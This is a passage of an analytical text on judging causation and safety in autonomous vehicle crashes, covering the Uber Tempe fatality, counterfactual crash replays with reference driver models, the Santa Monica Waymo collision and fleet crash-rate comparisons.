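| The software failed to predict her path | Probably | In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software started braking more than 4 seconds before impact and avoided her |
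| Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking | Probably | Volvo's simulation avoided her in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other 3 |
| The woman crossed in front of the car | Yes | She would not have been in its path |
| The software paused before emergency braking | Uncertain | The car would have hit her at a lower speed |
| Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked the videos of them | Possibly | A colleague or supervisor might have stopped the phone use |
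| Arizona did not review Uber's testing plans | Unknown | A review would have had to find the problems and make Uber correct them |

The braking equation used earlier for the shuttle gives an estimate of the pause's effect. When the pause began, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s (43 mph) and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². If the car had braked that hard immediately, it would have hit the woman at √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3), or about 7.8 m/s (17 mph), which she might well have survived. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. With both limits, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph, so removing the pause alone would have made little difference.

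The first four factors pass the test because the crash required all of them, like the inputs to an AND gate in a fault tree. In the stuck valve case, by contrast, neither cause passed because each was enough on its own. If we accept the evidence in the table, each of the four factors has a degree of responsibility of 1 because all were necessary, so that measure cannot rank them either.

The NTSB nevertheless named one probable cause, the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system while distracted by the phone. It listed Uber's poor safety management, the woman's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The "but for" test doesn't support this ranking, so it must rest on something else, such as a view about whose job it was to prevent the crash.

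The evidence for the individual answers varies in quality. Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Uber had switched off Volvo's system partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere. Leaving the system on might therefore have worked less well than the simulation suggests. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, provides some independent support for Volvo's result. A standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber's simulation tested several software changes together, so it cannot show which of them would have prevented the crash.

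The answer for the operator depends on what we imagine the operator doing instead of using the phone. The NTSB assumed the operator would have been attentive. But it also attributed the distraction to automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying close attention to a machine that rarely fails, so an operator without a phone might still have been daydreaming.

### Why-Because Analysis and hindsight

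Why-Because Analysis, which Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University developed with colleagues, combines the results of many "but for" tests in one diagram. The analyst first decides exactly which event was the accident, then looks for its immediate causes and checks each with the "but for" test. The analyst then repeats this for every cause. The result is a timeline and a graph without loops, in which arrows run from causes to effects.

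In the graph for the Tempe crash, the accident would be the fatal impact. Its immediate causes are the woman's position in the lane and the car's failure to slow down in time. That failure has three causes, since Uber's system, Volvo's system and the operator each failed to brake. The phone, the monotony of the task and Uber's lack of supervision contributed to the operator's inattention. The graph makes it harder to end the analysis at the operator, because each box prompts the analyst to ask what caused it.

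It can also expose gaps in an official account. In *Formalism Helps in Describing Accidents*, Ladkin and Loer found an omission in the stated probable cause of the 1979 DC-10 accident in Chicago. The body of the accident report included the missing information, but its absence from the probable cause affected public discussion of the accident.

Because Why-Because Analysis relies on the "but for" test, it has the same difficulty when either of two causes would be enough to produce the effect. Describing the effect more precisely can avoid this. If the detector missed the pedestrian and the valve was stuck, neither fault passes the test as a cause of "the shuttle did not brake", because the other would still have prevented braking. The missed detection does pass as a cause of "no command reached the valve", because a better detector would have led to a command.

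A broader criticism is that counterfactuals in accident reports reflect hindsight. Ruiz-Tagle gives two examples from aviation, where reports implied that Asiana Flight 214 would not have crashed if the pilots had been better trained, and that US Air Flight 1016 would not have crashed if the crew had not misjudged the weather. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that such statements describe events that did not happen instead of explaining those that did. Investigators who know the outcome can easily see when someone should have acted differently. The people involved did not know the outcome, and an investigator still has to explain why their actions made sense to them at the time.

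The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode since her training, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. She had also received a reward for her performance. She should have been watching the road, but saying so does not explain why a trained operator came to feel safe enough to watch television.

Defenders of counterfactuals can reply that a claim about causes need not be a judgement about people. Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility, which depends on what would have happened, from blame, which depends on what someone knew or should have known beforehand. By this standard, Uber is more open to blame than hindsight alone would suggest, because its training already prepared operators for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Investigators also need counterfactuals to prevent future accidents. When the NTSB recommended that Arizona require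 a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, it assumed that such plans would prevent crashes.

This reply seems right, but hindsight remains a problem when investigators choose remedies. They see the crash that a change would have prevented but not the crashes it might cause. Uber introduced the braking pause because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, and investigators can't tell from the Tempe crash alone how often that would happen. Uber later removed the pause and reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. Deciding whether removing the pause is safe at 45 mph requires evidence from many drives, including uneventful ones.

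### Proving causation in court

Courts have to reach their own conclusions about causes. In the United States, they cannot rely on the NTSB's conclusions, because federal law bars the use of any part of its accident reports in a civil action for damages.

In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 sets new rules on liability for defective products. According to CMS's *New evidence law in product liability* (2025), member states must implement it by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The previous directive still covers older vehicles. According to a European Parliament summary, the injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. They can also ask the court for access to relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds, which might include a driverless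 car's logs.

The directive makes the causal link easier to prove in two situations. In one, the claimant has proved the defect, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it. The court then presumes that the defect caused the damage, according to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*. This presumption would seem to apply when a vehicle whose detector often misses pedestrians hits one.

The other presumption is for complex cases. Chambers' *The New Product Liability Directive* sets out two conditions, both of which must hold even after the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence:

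- The claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect, the causal link or both, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity.
- The claimant shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely.

Courts will decide case by case what counts as excessive difficulty, and according to Mondaq they may take into account technologies such as machine learning. The rule exists because manufacturers "are better informed than the injured person", in the directive's words as quoted by the National Law Review.

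The directive does not define "likely" numerically, but failure rates can help a claimant show that a causal link is likely. If a defective detector misses 10 pedestrians in 100 and a sound one would miss 5 or fewer, the same calculation as for the headlights gives a probability of at least 50 per cent that a particular miss would not have happened without the defect. A claimant who shows that the defect more than doubled the miss rate has therefore shown that it probably caused the miss, unless something else about the case suggests otherwise. The claimant does not need to know how the network works to show this.

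The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. It has the software, the logs and often a simulator, so it can rerun the event with a properly working detector and try to show that the car would have hit the pedestrian anyway.

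## What can replaying a crash with a different driver show?

A counterfactual simulation replays a recorded or reconstructed event on a computer with one element changed, as when a manufacturer reruns a collision with a properly working detector. The element changed is often the driver. Engineers can replace a human who crashed with a driverless car, or a driverless car with a modelled human, and compare the outcomes.

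### The steps of a replay

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, replayed 38 near-crashes on American roads in which one car cut in sharply ahead of another. Their method has five steps:

1. **Reconstruct the event.** They recovered both cars' movements from the rear car's camera, radar and speed records, partly by drawing a box round the other car in the video.
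2. **Remove the original driver's response.** They found the moment when the rear car's deceleration reached 0.2 m/s² and kept its speed constant from then on, as though the driver had noticed nothing.
3. **Insert another driver.** A mathematical model of a driver took control of the rear car as soon as its rules called for braking.
4. **Decide what everyone else does.** The car cutting in followed its recorded path, whatever the rear car did.
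5. **Compare the outcomes.** They checked whether the cars collided, and whether the model braked earlier or later than the human had.

This is Pearl's three-step method applied to traffic, with the new driver as the changed equation. Step 4 in the list also assumes that the front car would follow its recorded path whatever the rear car did. On a real road, the driver cutting in might notice that the rear car was not slowing and pull back, so a complete causal model would have an arrow from the rear car to the front car, which step 4 removes.

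### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo used replays to test its software on crashes too rare to encounter in ordinary test driving. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo now carries passengers. They replaced the human drivers with Waymo's software one at a time, which gave 91 simulations.

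In 52 of these simulations, the software replaced the initiator, the road user whose unexpected move led to the crash, and no collision occurred. This is unsurprising, because a car that stops at red lights and stays in its lane seldom makes the move that starts a crash. In the other 39, the software replaced the responder, the road user who had to react to that move. It avoided the collision in 32 of these (82 per cent), made it less severe in 4 (10 per cent) and changed little in 3 (8 per cent). In those last three, another vehicle hit the car from behind, as in the original crash.

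Scanlon and colleagues had only police reports to work from, and they warn that this could affect the results. At 20 m/s (45 mph), a half-second error in the reconstruction misplaces a car by 10 metres, which can easily change whether it hits anything.

Replaying only crashes cannot show whether a new driver would crash where humans do not, even if every reconstruction is perfect. Humans crashed in all 72 cases, so a new driver could reduce the number of collisions but not increase it. Suppose humans crash in 10 of 1,000 dangerous situations, and a new driver avoids 9 of those crashes but crashes in 12 of the 990 situations that humans handle safely. Replaying the 10 crashes would show a 90 per cent success rate, although the new driver crashes 13 times in total. The engineers who tested TCAS could count the near-collisions it induced because they also simulated encounters that were safe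 without it. For driverless cars, fleet crash rates include both collisions that a human driver would also have had and those that a human would have avoided.

### Collisions that a safety operator prevented

In test driving, a human at the wheel may prevent a collision that engineers need to know about. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator ready to take over, and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. The cars had 18 contacts with other road users or objects, including very minor ones. Simulations of what would have happened if the operators had not taken over produced another 29 contacts.

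None of the 47 contacts would be expected to cause severe or life-threatening injuries, but in eight of them an airbag inflated or probably would have. Five of those eight were simulated, so a count of only actual collisions would have left out most of the worst events.

Waymo started the simulation at the moment of takeover. It gave its software the car's position and speed, along with the recorded sensor data, and calculated where the car would have gone. It used the software version that had been running on the day, because a newer one had already been improved using lessons from these takeovers. Waymo then checked whether the car's simulated path overlapped with anyone else's recorded path.

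An overlap in the simulation did not necessarily mean that there would have been a real collision. Schwall and colleagues imagine a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian does not want to cross, takes over and speeds up, so the driver behind never has to brake. If the simulated car keeps slowing while the car behind repeats its recorded path, they collide in the simulation, although a real driver would probably have braked. In such cases, Waymo replaced the recorded path with a model of how the other person would respond. More than 99.9 per cent of takeovers produced no simulated contact.

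Each of these models responded to a given situation in the same way every time, which can hide a real risk. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 18 metres apart, and the one in front brakes. If both brake equally hard, the second stops in time only if its driver reacts within 18/15 = 1.2 seconds. In a simulation where the driver always reacts in 1 second, the cars never collide. But if 3 drivers in 10 take longer than 1.2 seconds, the chance of a collision is 30 per cent.

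Waymo also used the response models only where paths overlapped, so the models could remove predicted contacts but never add any. This is usually reasonable, because people try to avoid collisions. However, a recorded path can include another driver's swerve in response to the operator, which might not have happened without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues describe the simulations as "informative, but not definitive".

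### Choosing a reference driver

The result of a replay can depend heavily on the driver model. Bärgman, Boda and Dozza (2017), in *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes*, replayed 34 rear-end crashes to estimate how many a collision warning would have prevented. The estimates differed greatly between models with different assumptions about how drivers behave. The choice of model made little difference for automatic emergency braking, which does not depend on the driver's reaction.

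For a safety assessment, the model has to represent a good driver. Outperforming the people in the Chandler crashes is a low standard, since some of them may have been drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A reference driver is a mathematical model of how such a driver would respond, which gives assessors a benchmark they can calculate.

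UN Regulation 157, on cars that keep themselves in their lane on motorways, contains two reference driver models. Assessors can use them to decide whether a human could have prevented a collision when another car cuts in, the car ahead brakes, or a car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one. Both models can only brake, not steer. The table gives their rules for a car cutting in, as Olleja and colleagues describe them, and the results of the 38 replays.

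| | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a reaction | The other car moves more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | The two cars' predicted paths suggest a possible collision |
| When it brakes | After 0.4 s to perceive the risk and 0.75 s to reach the brakes, if a collision is then less than 2 s away | When a risk score between 0 and 1 rises above zero |
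| How hard it brakes | 7.6 m/s², reached in 0.6 s | Up to 4 m/s² for a developing risk and up to 6 m/s² for an imminent collision |
| Timing compared with the humans | Later in 27 of 34 events, by a median of 0.5 s over all 34 | Earlier in 28 of 38 events, by a median of 0.7 s over all 38 |
| Collisions | 3 | 0 |

The humans had avoided a collision in all 38 events. The "competent and careful" model crashed in three of them, and in four others it did not brake at all but still avoided a crash. If the rear driver had not reacted, only 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash, so the model failed in 3 of the 24 events where the driver had to react to avoid one.

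This is because the model's delay is fixed at 1.15 seconds, whereas a human can react sooner to a sudden swerve than to a slow drift. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide starts from the centre of a lane 3.5 metres wide. If it drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s, it is 10 centimetres over the line when the model starts to brake. If it cuts in at 1.5 m/s, it is 1.25 metres over. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast.

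The Fuzzy Safety Model errs in the other direction. It braked more than two seconds before the human in five events, and in one event it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. An assessor who relied on it might call a collision preventable because the model had already slowed down for a slight wobble that even a careful person would ignore. The first model might instead lead an assessor to accept a driverless car that hits vehicles ordinary drivers avoid.

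The human drivers in these events were also an imperfect standard. They came from a study that put cameras and radar in the cars of more than 3,000 American volunteers, and two-thirds of the drivers in the 38 events were under 35. Olleja and colleagues think these drivers were probably average or somewhat worse. That strengthens the case against the first model, since a careful driver should have reacted no later than they did, but weakens the case against the second, because a careful driver might well brake earlier than an average one, though probably not for a car two lanes away.

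### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo developed its own reference driver, NIEON (Non-Impaired, with Eyes ON the conflict). According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022), it did this to exclude impairment, drowsiness and distraction from the comparison. Unlike any real driver, the modelled driver is always attentive.

In *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used this model to re-examine the Chandler crashes. They studied 16 responder simulations in which Waymo's car faced a conflict, excluding those in which another vehicle hit it from behind. Waymo's software avoided 12 of the 16 collisions and NIEON avoided 10. Waymo's software removed 93 per cent of the serious-injury risk and NIEON 84 per cent, so the remaining risk was more than twice as high with NIEON. Waymo's software also had the lower injury risk in all 16 events.

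A difference of two collisions in 16 is small, and Waymo supplied the software, the simulator and the benchmark. In one respect, though, the benchmark favours the human driver. According to Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, the simulator tries braking, swerving left and swerving right for NIEON and keeps whichever turns out best. A real driver has to choose one without knowing the result.

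Waymo uses the NIEON model as a benchmark when deciding whether new software is ready for the road. The software has to do at least as well as the model across each group of similar scenarios, such as those with the same kind of conflict and road user, but not in every scenario. Grouping prevents good results with cars from hiding poor ones with cyclists. The test does not weight scenarios by how often they occur, so it does not produce a crash rate. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the model require expert judgement.

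NIEON takes over only once there is a conflict, and starts with the speed and position that Waymo's software had at that point. Scanlon and colleagues chose this to measure the response alone. The Chandler results suggest that the comparison leaves out much of the software's benefit. Of the 39 responder simulations, 3 ended with a vehicle hitting Waymo's car from behind and 16 went into the NIEON comparison. In the other 20, Waymo's car seems to have avoided the conflict altogether, and the comparison omits that benefit. The comparison also cannot show whether the software approached a dangerous place too fast, because NIEON starts at the same speed.

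### A reference driver that can be surprised

In June 2026, Waymo announced a more detailed model, developed with Delft University of Technology and called ReD (Reference Driver). NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react, whereas ReD also simulates how the person decides what to do. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, explain how it works. They built it on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which living things act so as to minimise surprise. The modelled driver expects and prefers to make progress, stay in lane and avoid collisions. At each moment, the model goes through four steps:

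1. It estimates the other vehicle's distance and speed from its apparent size and how quickly that size is growing. Growth below a certain threshold goes unnoticed.
2. It predicts a range of paths that the other vehicle might take. At first it favours paths that obey traffic rules, but it gives up this assumption if the vehicle starts to break them.
3. It measures how badly the driver's current plan fits these predictions and adds the result, called surprise, to a running total.
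4. If the total reaches a threshold, it compares a limited number of new plans and adopts the best one. Otherwise it continues with the old plan.

In one simulation, the modelled driver is following 1.5 seconds behind another car at 15 m/s when that car brakes hard. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake, for a total reaction time of 1.4 seconds. With a shorter gap, reaction time tends to be shorter, as it is for people.

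Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations. In one, a car ahead brakes suddenly, and the model's reaction times and braking agree well with earlier studies of drivers. In the other, an oncoming car steers into the driver's lane at a steep, medium or shallow angle. They compared the model with 21 or 22 people per angle in a British driving simulator. At the steep and shallow angles, most people steered out of the way, and the model usually steered to the same side. At the medium angle, most people collided, and so did the model in 82 per cent of its runs. At the shallow angle, however, the model typically steered at least half a second later than the people did.

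Schumann and colleagues then tested the model on a scenario in which a car turns right into the driver's path at a junction. The human data came from a Canadian simulator study, with 26 first attempts at each of two versions of the scenario. They report that the model closely reproduced human behaviour there as well, which is better evidence than the first two results because they had not adjusted the model to fit these data.

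The model can closely match ordinary people without being careful and competent. If ReD is the benchmark, a driverless car could collide with the oncoming car at the medium angle and still do as well as the reference driver. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a careful driver would also have collided. When Schumann and colleagues let the model consider ten times as many plans, its collision rate at that angle fell from 82 to 52 per cent. Anyone who uses the model as a benchmark therefore sets the safety standard partly by choosing how many plans it may consider.

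According to Waymo, ReD can also represent how a competent driver anticipates danger and stays out of conflicts. The three published tests provide little evidence of this, because each begins with another vehicle doing something unexpected, and none involves a pedestrian. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so academics can test the claim.

### The collision in Santa Monica

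At about 8.30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car queuing for the school and run across the street between it and a large SUV ahead. She reported minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before hitting her. Waymo said its peer-reviewed model predicted that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). It said the difference demonstrated the safety benefit of its software.

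The company did not name the model or give the assumptions behind the figure. If it was NIEON, the modelled human also approached at 17 mph, and the comparison shows only which would have braked sooner. With constant braking of 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.6 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.3 metres. A car at 17 mph covers the 2.3-metre difference in about 0.3 seconds. The claim therefore implies that the software braked about 0.3 seconds sooner than an attentive person would have, which is quite believable.

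A slightly lower approach speed would have mattered at least as much. When a car brakes at a constant rate, the square of its speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253. A car approaching at √253, or about 16 mph, and braking equally hard over the same distance would have stopped just before reaching her.

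The equation used earlier for the shuttle extends this to the human driver. In the table's scenario, the girl appears 8.9 metres ahead. The human starts braking after 1 second and the car after 0.7 seconds, and both then brake at 7 m/s². These invented values reproduce Waymo's two impact speeds, but they simplify the event because real braking takes time to build up.

| Approach speed | Impact speed with the car's reaction | Impact speed with the human's reaction |
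|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 16 mph | Stops in time | 12 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 8 mph |
| 14 mph | Stops in time | 3 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

So a human who approached at 14 mph would have hit her more gently than the Waymo did, despite reacting more slowly. Whether the software outperformed a careful driver depends on whether such a driver would have been going 3 mph slower outside a school at drop-off time.

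Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in driverless car safety, thinks a careful driver would have been more cautious. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that a child emerging from between cars is entirely predictable at that time and place. He considers models like NIEON useful but insufficient, because they leave out the caution a driver should show before anyone is visible. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that a careful driver might have taken another route. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal regulator, called for Waymo to release its video so others could see what the girl was doing before she ran out.

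Other experts have compared the car with the people who actually drive past schools. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, points out that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many humans in school zones, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe. Riggs and Koopman can both be right, because they compare the car with different drivers. The British Act and Koopman's argument both use the careful driver as the standard, but a city deciding whether robotaxis would reduce injuries would need to know how its current drivers behave.

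### What to hold fixed

Any replay of the Santa Monica collision has to start at some moment and leave everything before it unchanged, so the choice of that moment determines what the replay can show.

| What the new driver controls | What stays as it was | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The response after the girl appears | The car's speed and position, and the girl's path | Did the car react better than an attentive human? |
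| Speed and position from the last corner onwards | The route, and the moment when she set off | Would a careful driver on this street have hit her? |
| The route and time of the trip | The school's drop-off traffic | Would a more cautious operator have kept the car away? |

Waymo's 14 mph figure seems to answer only the question in the first row. The third row concerns the operational design domain. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of Waymo's report of the crash, records that the car was inside its domain. This confirms that Waymo allowed its cars to drive there, but doesn't show that doing so was wise.

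In the second row, timing matters as well as speed. As in the shuttle example, a driver who had gone more slowly since the corner would have been further back when the girl ran out. She came from the car's left and was hit near its front-right headlight, so she was almost across, and a car that arrived a moment later might have missed her even without stopping. By the same reasoning, a speeding driver might have hit her much harder or passed before she ran out.

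All these replays also assume that she would have run in the same way whatever the car did. She might have waited for a faster car, or hesitated if she heard the car brake. The recording shows her reaction to only one car, so an analyst would have to model how she would have reacted to a different one, as Waymo did for other road users in the takeover study. Modelling a range of plausible reactions would give a range of impact speeds, which would be more informative than a single figure.

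The same weakness affects the replays of cars cutting in. Olleja and colleagues reconstructed only two vehicles, so the Fuzzy Safety Model could brake early without risk of a third car hitting it from behind. A benchmark that brakes whenever another car moves slightly sideways will look safer in a simulation without following traffic than it would on a motorway.

The federal investigations cover the car's approach as well as its braking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an inquiry on 28 January to find out whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given the school, the time and the children nearby (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

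The NTSB is conducting its own investigation. Its preliminary account from March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), places the crash in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a zone with a 15 mph limit. In the simplified calculation, a car that had stayed at 15 mph for those 40 feet would have stopped in time. The car could still have obeyed the lower limit, since gentle acceleration from 15 mph would have brought it to 17 mph within that distance. NHTSA's account mentions double-parked vehicles, whereas the NTSB describes a queue of five cars waiting at a stop sign. The difference could affect how much danger a careful driver would have expected.

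At a Senate hearing in February, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, repeated that the car had avoided a more serious accident (Medill on the Hill, *Tesla, Waymo execs testify in Senate's self-driving vehicles debate*, 2026). NHTSA later asked Waymo to give its assessment of the causes and explain how its cars recognise school zones and groups of children. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the spaces for the answers are blank. In November, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times about a separate inquiry, mentioned the January investigation but gave no outcome.

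NHTSA also asked for video of the 30 seconds before the impact. At 17 mph, that would cover more than 200 metres of driving, enough to include the turn at the school and the whole approach. An analyst with that recording could start the replay at the corner and test how fast a careful driver would have gone past the queue.

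## Do crash records show that deployed systems prevent harm?

The safety claim that a driverless fleet has "fewer crashes than humans" means that people driving the same trips would have had more crashes. The fleet's crashes are on record, but nobody drove those trips by hand, so analysts have to estimate the human figure, called the benchmark, from other trips on similar streets, at similar hours and in similar weather. They also have to decide who, if anyone, would have been driving. A robotaxi ride may replace a ride with a professional driver in a recent car, a drive home by someone who has been drinking, or a walk.

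### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo publishes the largest comparison of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
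| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower (841 fewer crashes) |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower (357 fewer) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower (55 fewer) |

The benchmark comes from police crash records and official traffic estimates for the same areas. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven little. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashed. Comparing that record with the 1.9 figure would make an average fleet look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

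### Where and when the cars drive

Robotaxis go where passengers want them, which is often the busy centre of a city. To allow for this, Waymo uses a method from Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, who also work at the company. They divide each area into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculate

benchmark = Σ_s (m_s × h_s) / Σ_s m_s

where m_s is the distance Waymo drove in cell s and h_s is the human crash rate there. This is the adjustment formula from the luminance example, with location in place of weather.

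The correction can lower or raise the human benchmark. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, where people crash less than in the rest of the city, so a city-wide benchmark would have overstated Waymo's safety relative to human drivers. Waymo then expanded into the north-east. By mid-2024 the correction raised the human rate for police-reported crashes by 38 per cent, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles.

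The correction affects the conclusion less than you would expect from its size. Waymo now reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. If the correction there is still 38 per cent, removing it would leave a reduction of 86 per cent.

Waymo's published benchmark does not adjust for time of day, because the traffic data are annual averages. Waymo drove 40 per cent of its San Francisco miles between 6.30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24 per cent for human drivers. Chen and colleagues calculate that adjusting for this alone would raise the human rate by 5 per cent for injury crashes and 16 per cent for crashes in which an airbag deploys, so the omission makes Waymo look less safe by comparison. Ignoring weather may make Waymo look safer, since its cars stop operating in very heavy rain or fog and people often don't. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for differences within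 a geographic cell, such as between a main road and the back streets beside it. Such remaining differences would have to make the benchmark 5.6 times too high to account for the whole gap in injury rates.

### What counts as a crash

Companies have had to report incidents to the federal regulator that are far more trivial than those people report to the police. Until a 2025 amendment, a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash. Human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes and a third of their injury crashes.

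Waymo deals with this by concentrating on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, which companies must always report. It also raises the human injury crash rate, assuming that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. The airbag comparison shows an 82 per cent reduction without any such adjustment.

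Other measures of severity can mislead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) counted 791 crashes in the federal data after which only the automated car needed towing, and 159 after which the other vehicle did. Operators collect an automated car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. If a crash counts as serious whenever any vehicle is towed, reversing accidents seem to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human-driven ones, but driverless cars have no serious reversing accidents if only a tow of the other vehicle counts.

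### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by motor insurers, approached the reporting problem differently in *Rise of the machines* (2026). Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the companies' descriptions of each incident from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted an inflated airbag as reportable, but not a complaint of pain from someone who left the scene.

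Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 22 per cent were classed as reportable or possibly reportable. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so the crash rate was calculated from its 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That rate was 68 per cent lower than the rate for human drivers in the same areas and years. Per mile, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often.

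The coders' judgement is the weak point, but we can calculate how many mistakes it would take to erase the difference between the fleet and human drivers. At the human rate, the fleet would have had about 200 reportable crashes instead of 64, so the coders would have had to wrongly exclude about 136. According to Jang, police were involved in 16 per cent of the crashes that IIHS classed as not reportable, or about 92 across all companies. Even if all 92 were driverless Waymo crashes that belonged in the count, the total would be 156, still 22 per cent below the human figure.

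The results for individual cities are less consistent.

| | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |

Austin had few driverless miles before 2025, so the IIHS figure there means little. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco figure. Chen and colleagues note that some Californian police forces send the state reports of only some of their damage-only crashes, or none. That would make human drivers look safer than they are in the IIHS comparison, but not in a comparison of injuries. It can't fully explain the figure unless police in Los Angeles, who are under the same state rules, report more of their crashes.

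### What the agreement is worth

The two studies found nearly the same reduction in injury crashes overall, 81 per cent (IIHS) and 82 per cent (Waymo). IIHS chose its own definition of a crash and used its own coders, so Waymo's analytical choices are unlikely to have produced the result.

The studies' agreement is much weaker evidence against errors that they share. Both take their mileage from Waymo, their crash reports from the companies and their data on human drivers' crashes from police records. They also overlap, since Waymo's total includes the driverless miles that IIHS studied. Two of the three IIHS authors had earlier helped Waymo's researchers write a checklist of good practice for such studies. If robotaxi trips are easier than other trips in some way that isn't recorded in any database, both studies overstate the benefit.

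Jang's analysis offers a partial check because it doesn't use mileage. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found that driverless cars struck another vehicle 0.12 times for each time they were struck (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1. The IIHS figures imply a similar ratio of 0.15 (0.09/0.60). Mileage cancels out of this ratio, so inflated mileage could not explain why it is low.

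The companies still wrote the reports. Jang had a language model read the narratives, but it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed the automated car striking the other vehicle, so Jang used the contact records for the ratio. Human coders who rely on the same narratives may make the same mistake.

### Which humans, in which cars?

Waymo's benchmark includes all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so the comparison does not show that its cars outperform a careful driver. Waymo compares its software with an attentive reference driver in simulation, but calculating a crash rate for real attentive drivers would require knowing how many miles people drive while sober and alert, which nobody records. If careful drivers had half the average injury crash rate, for example, Waymo's rate would be 64 per cent lower than theirs.

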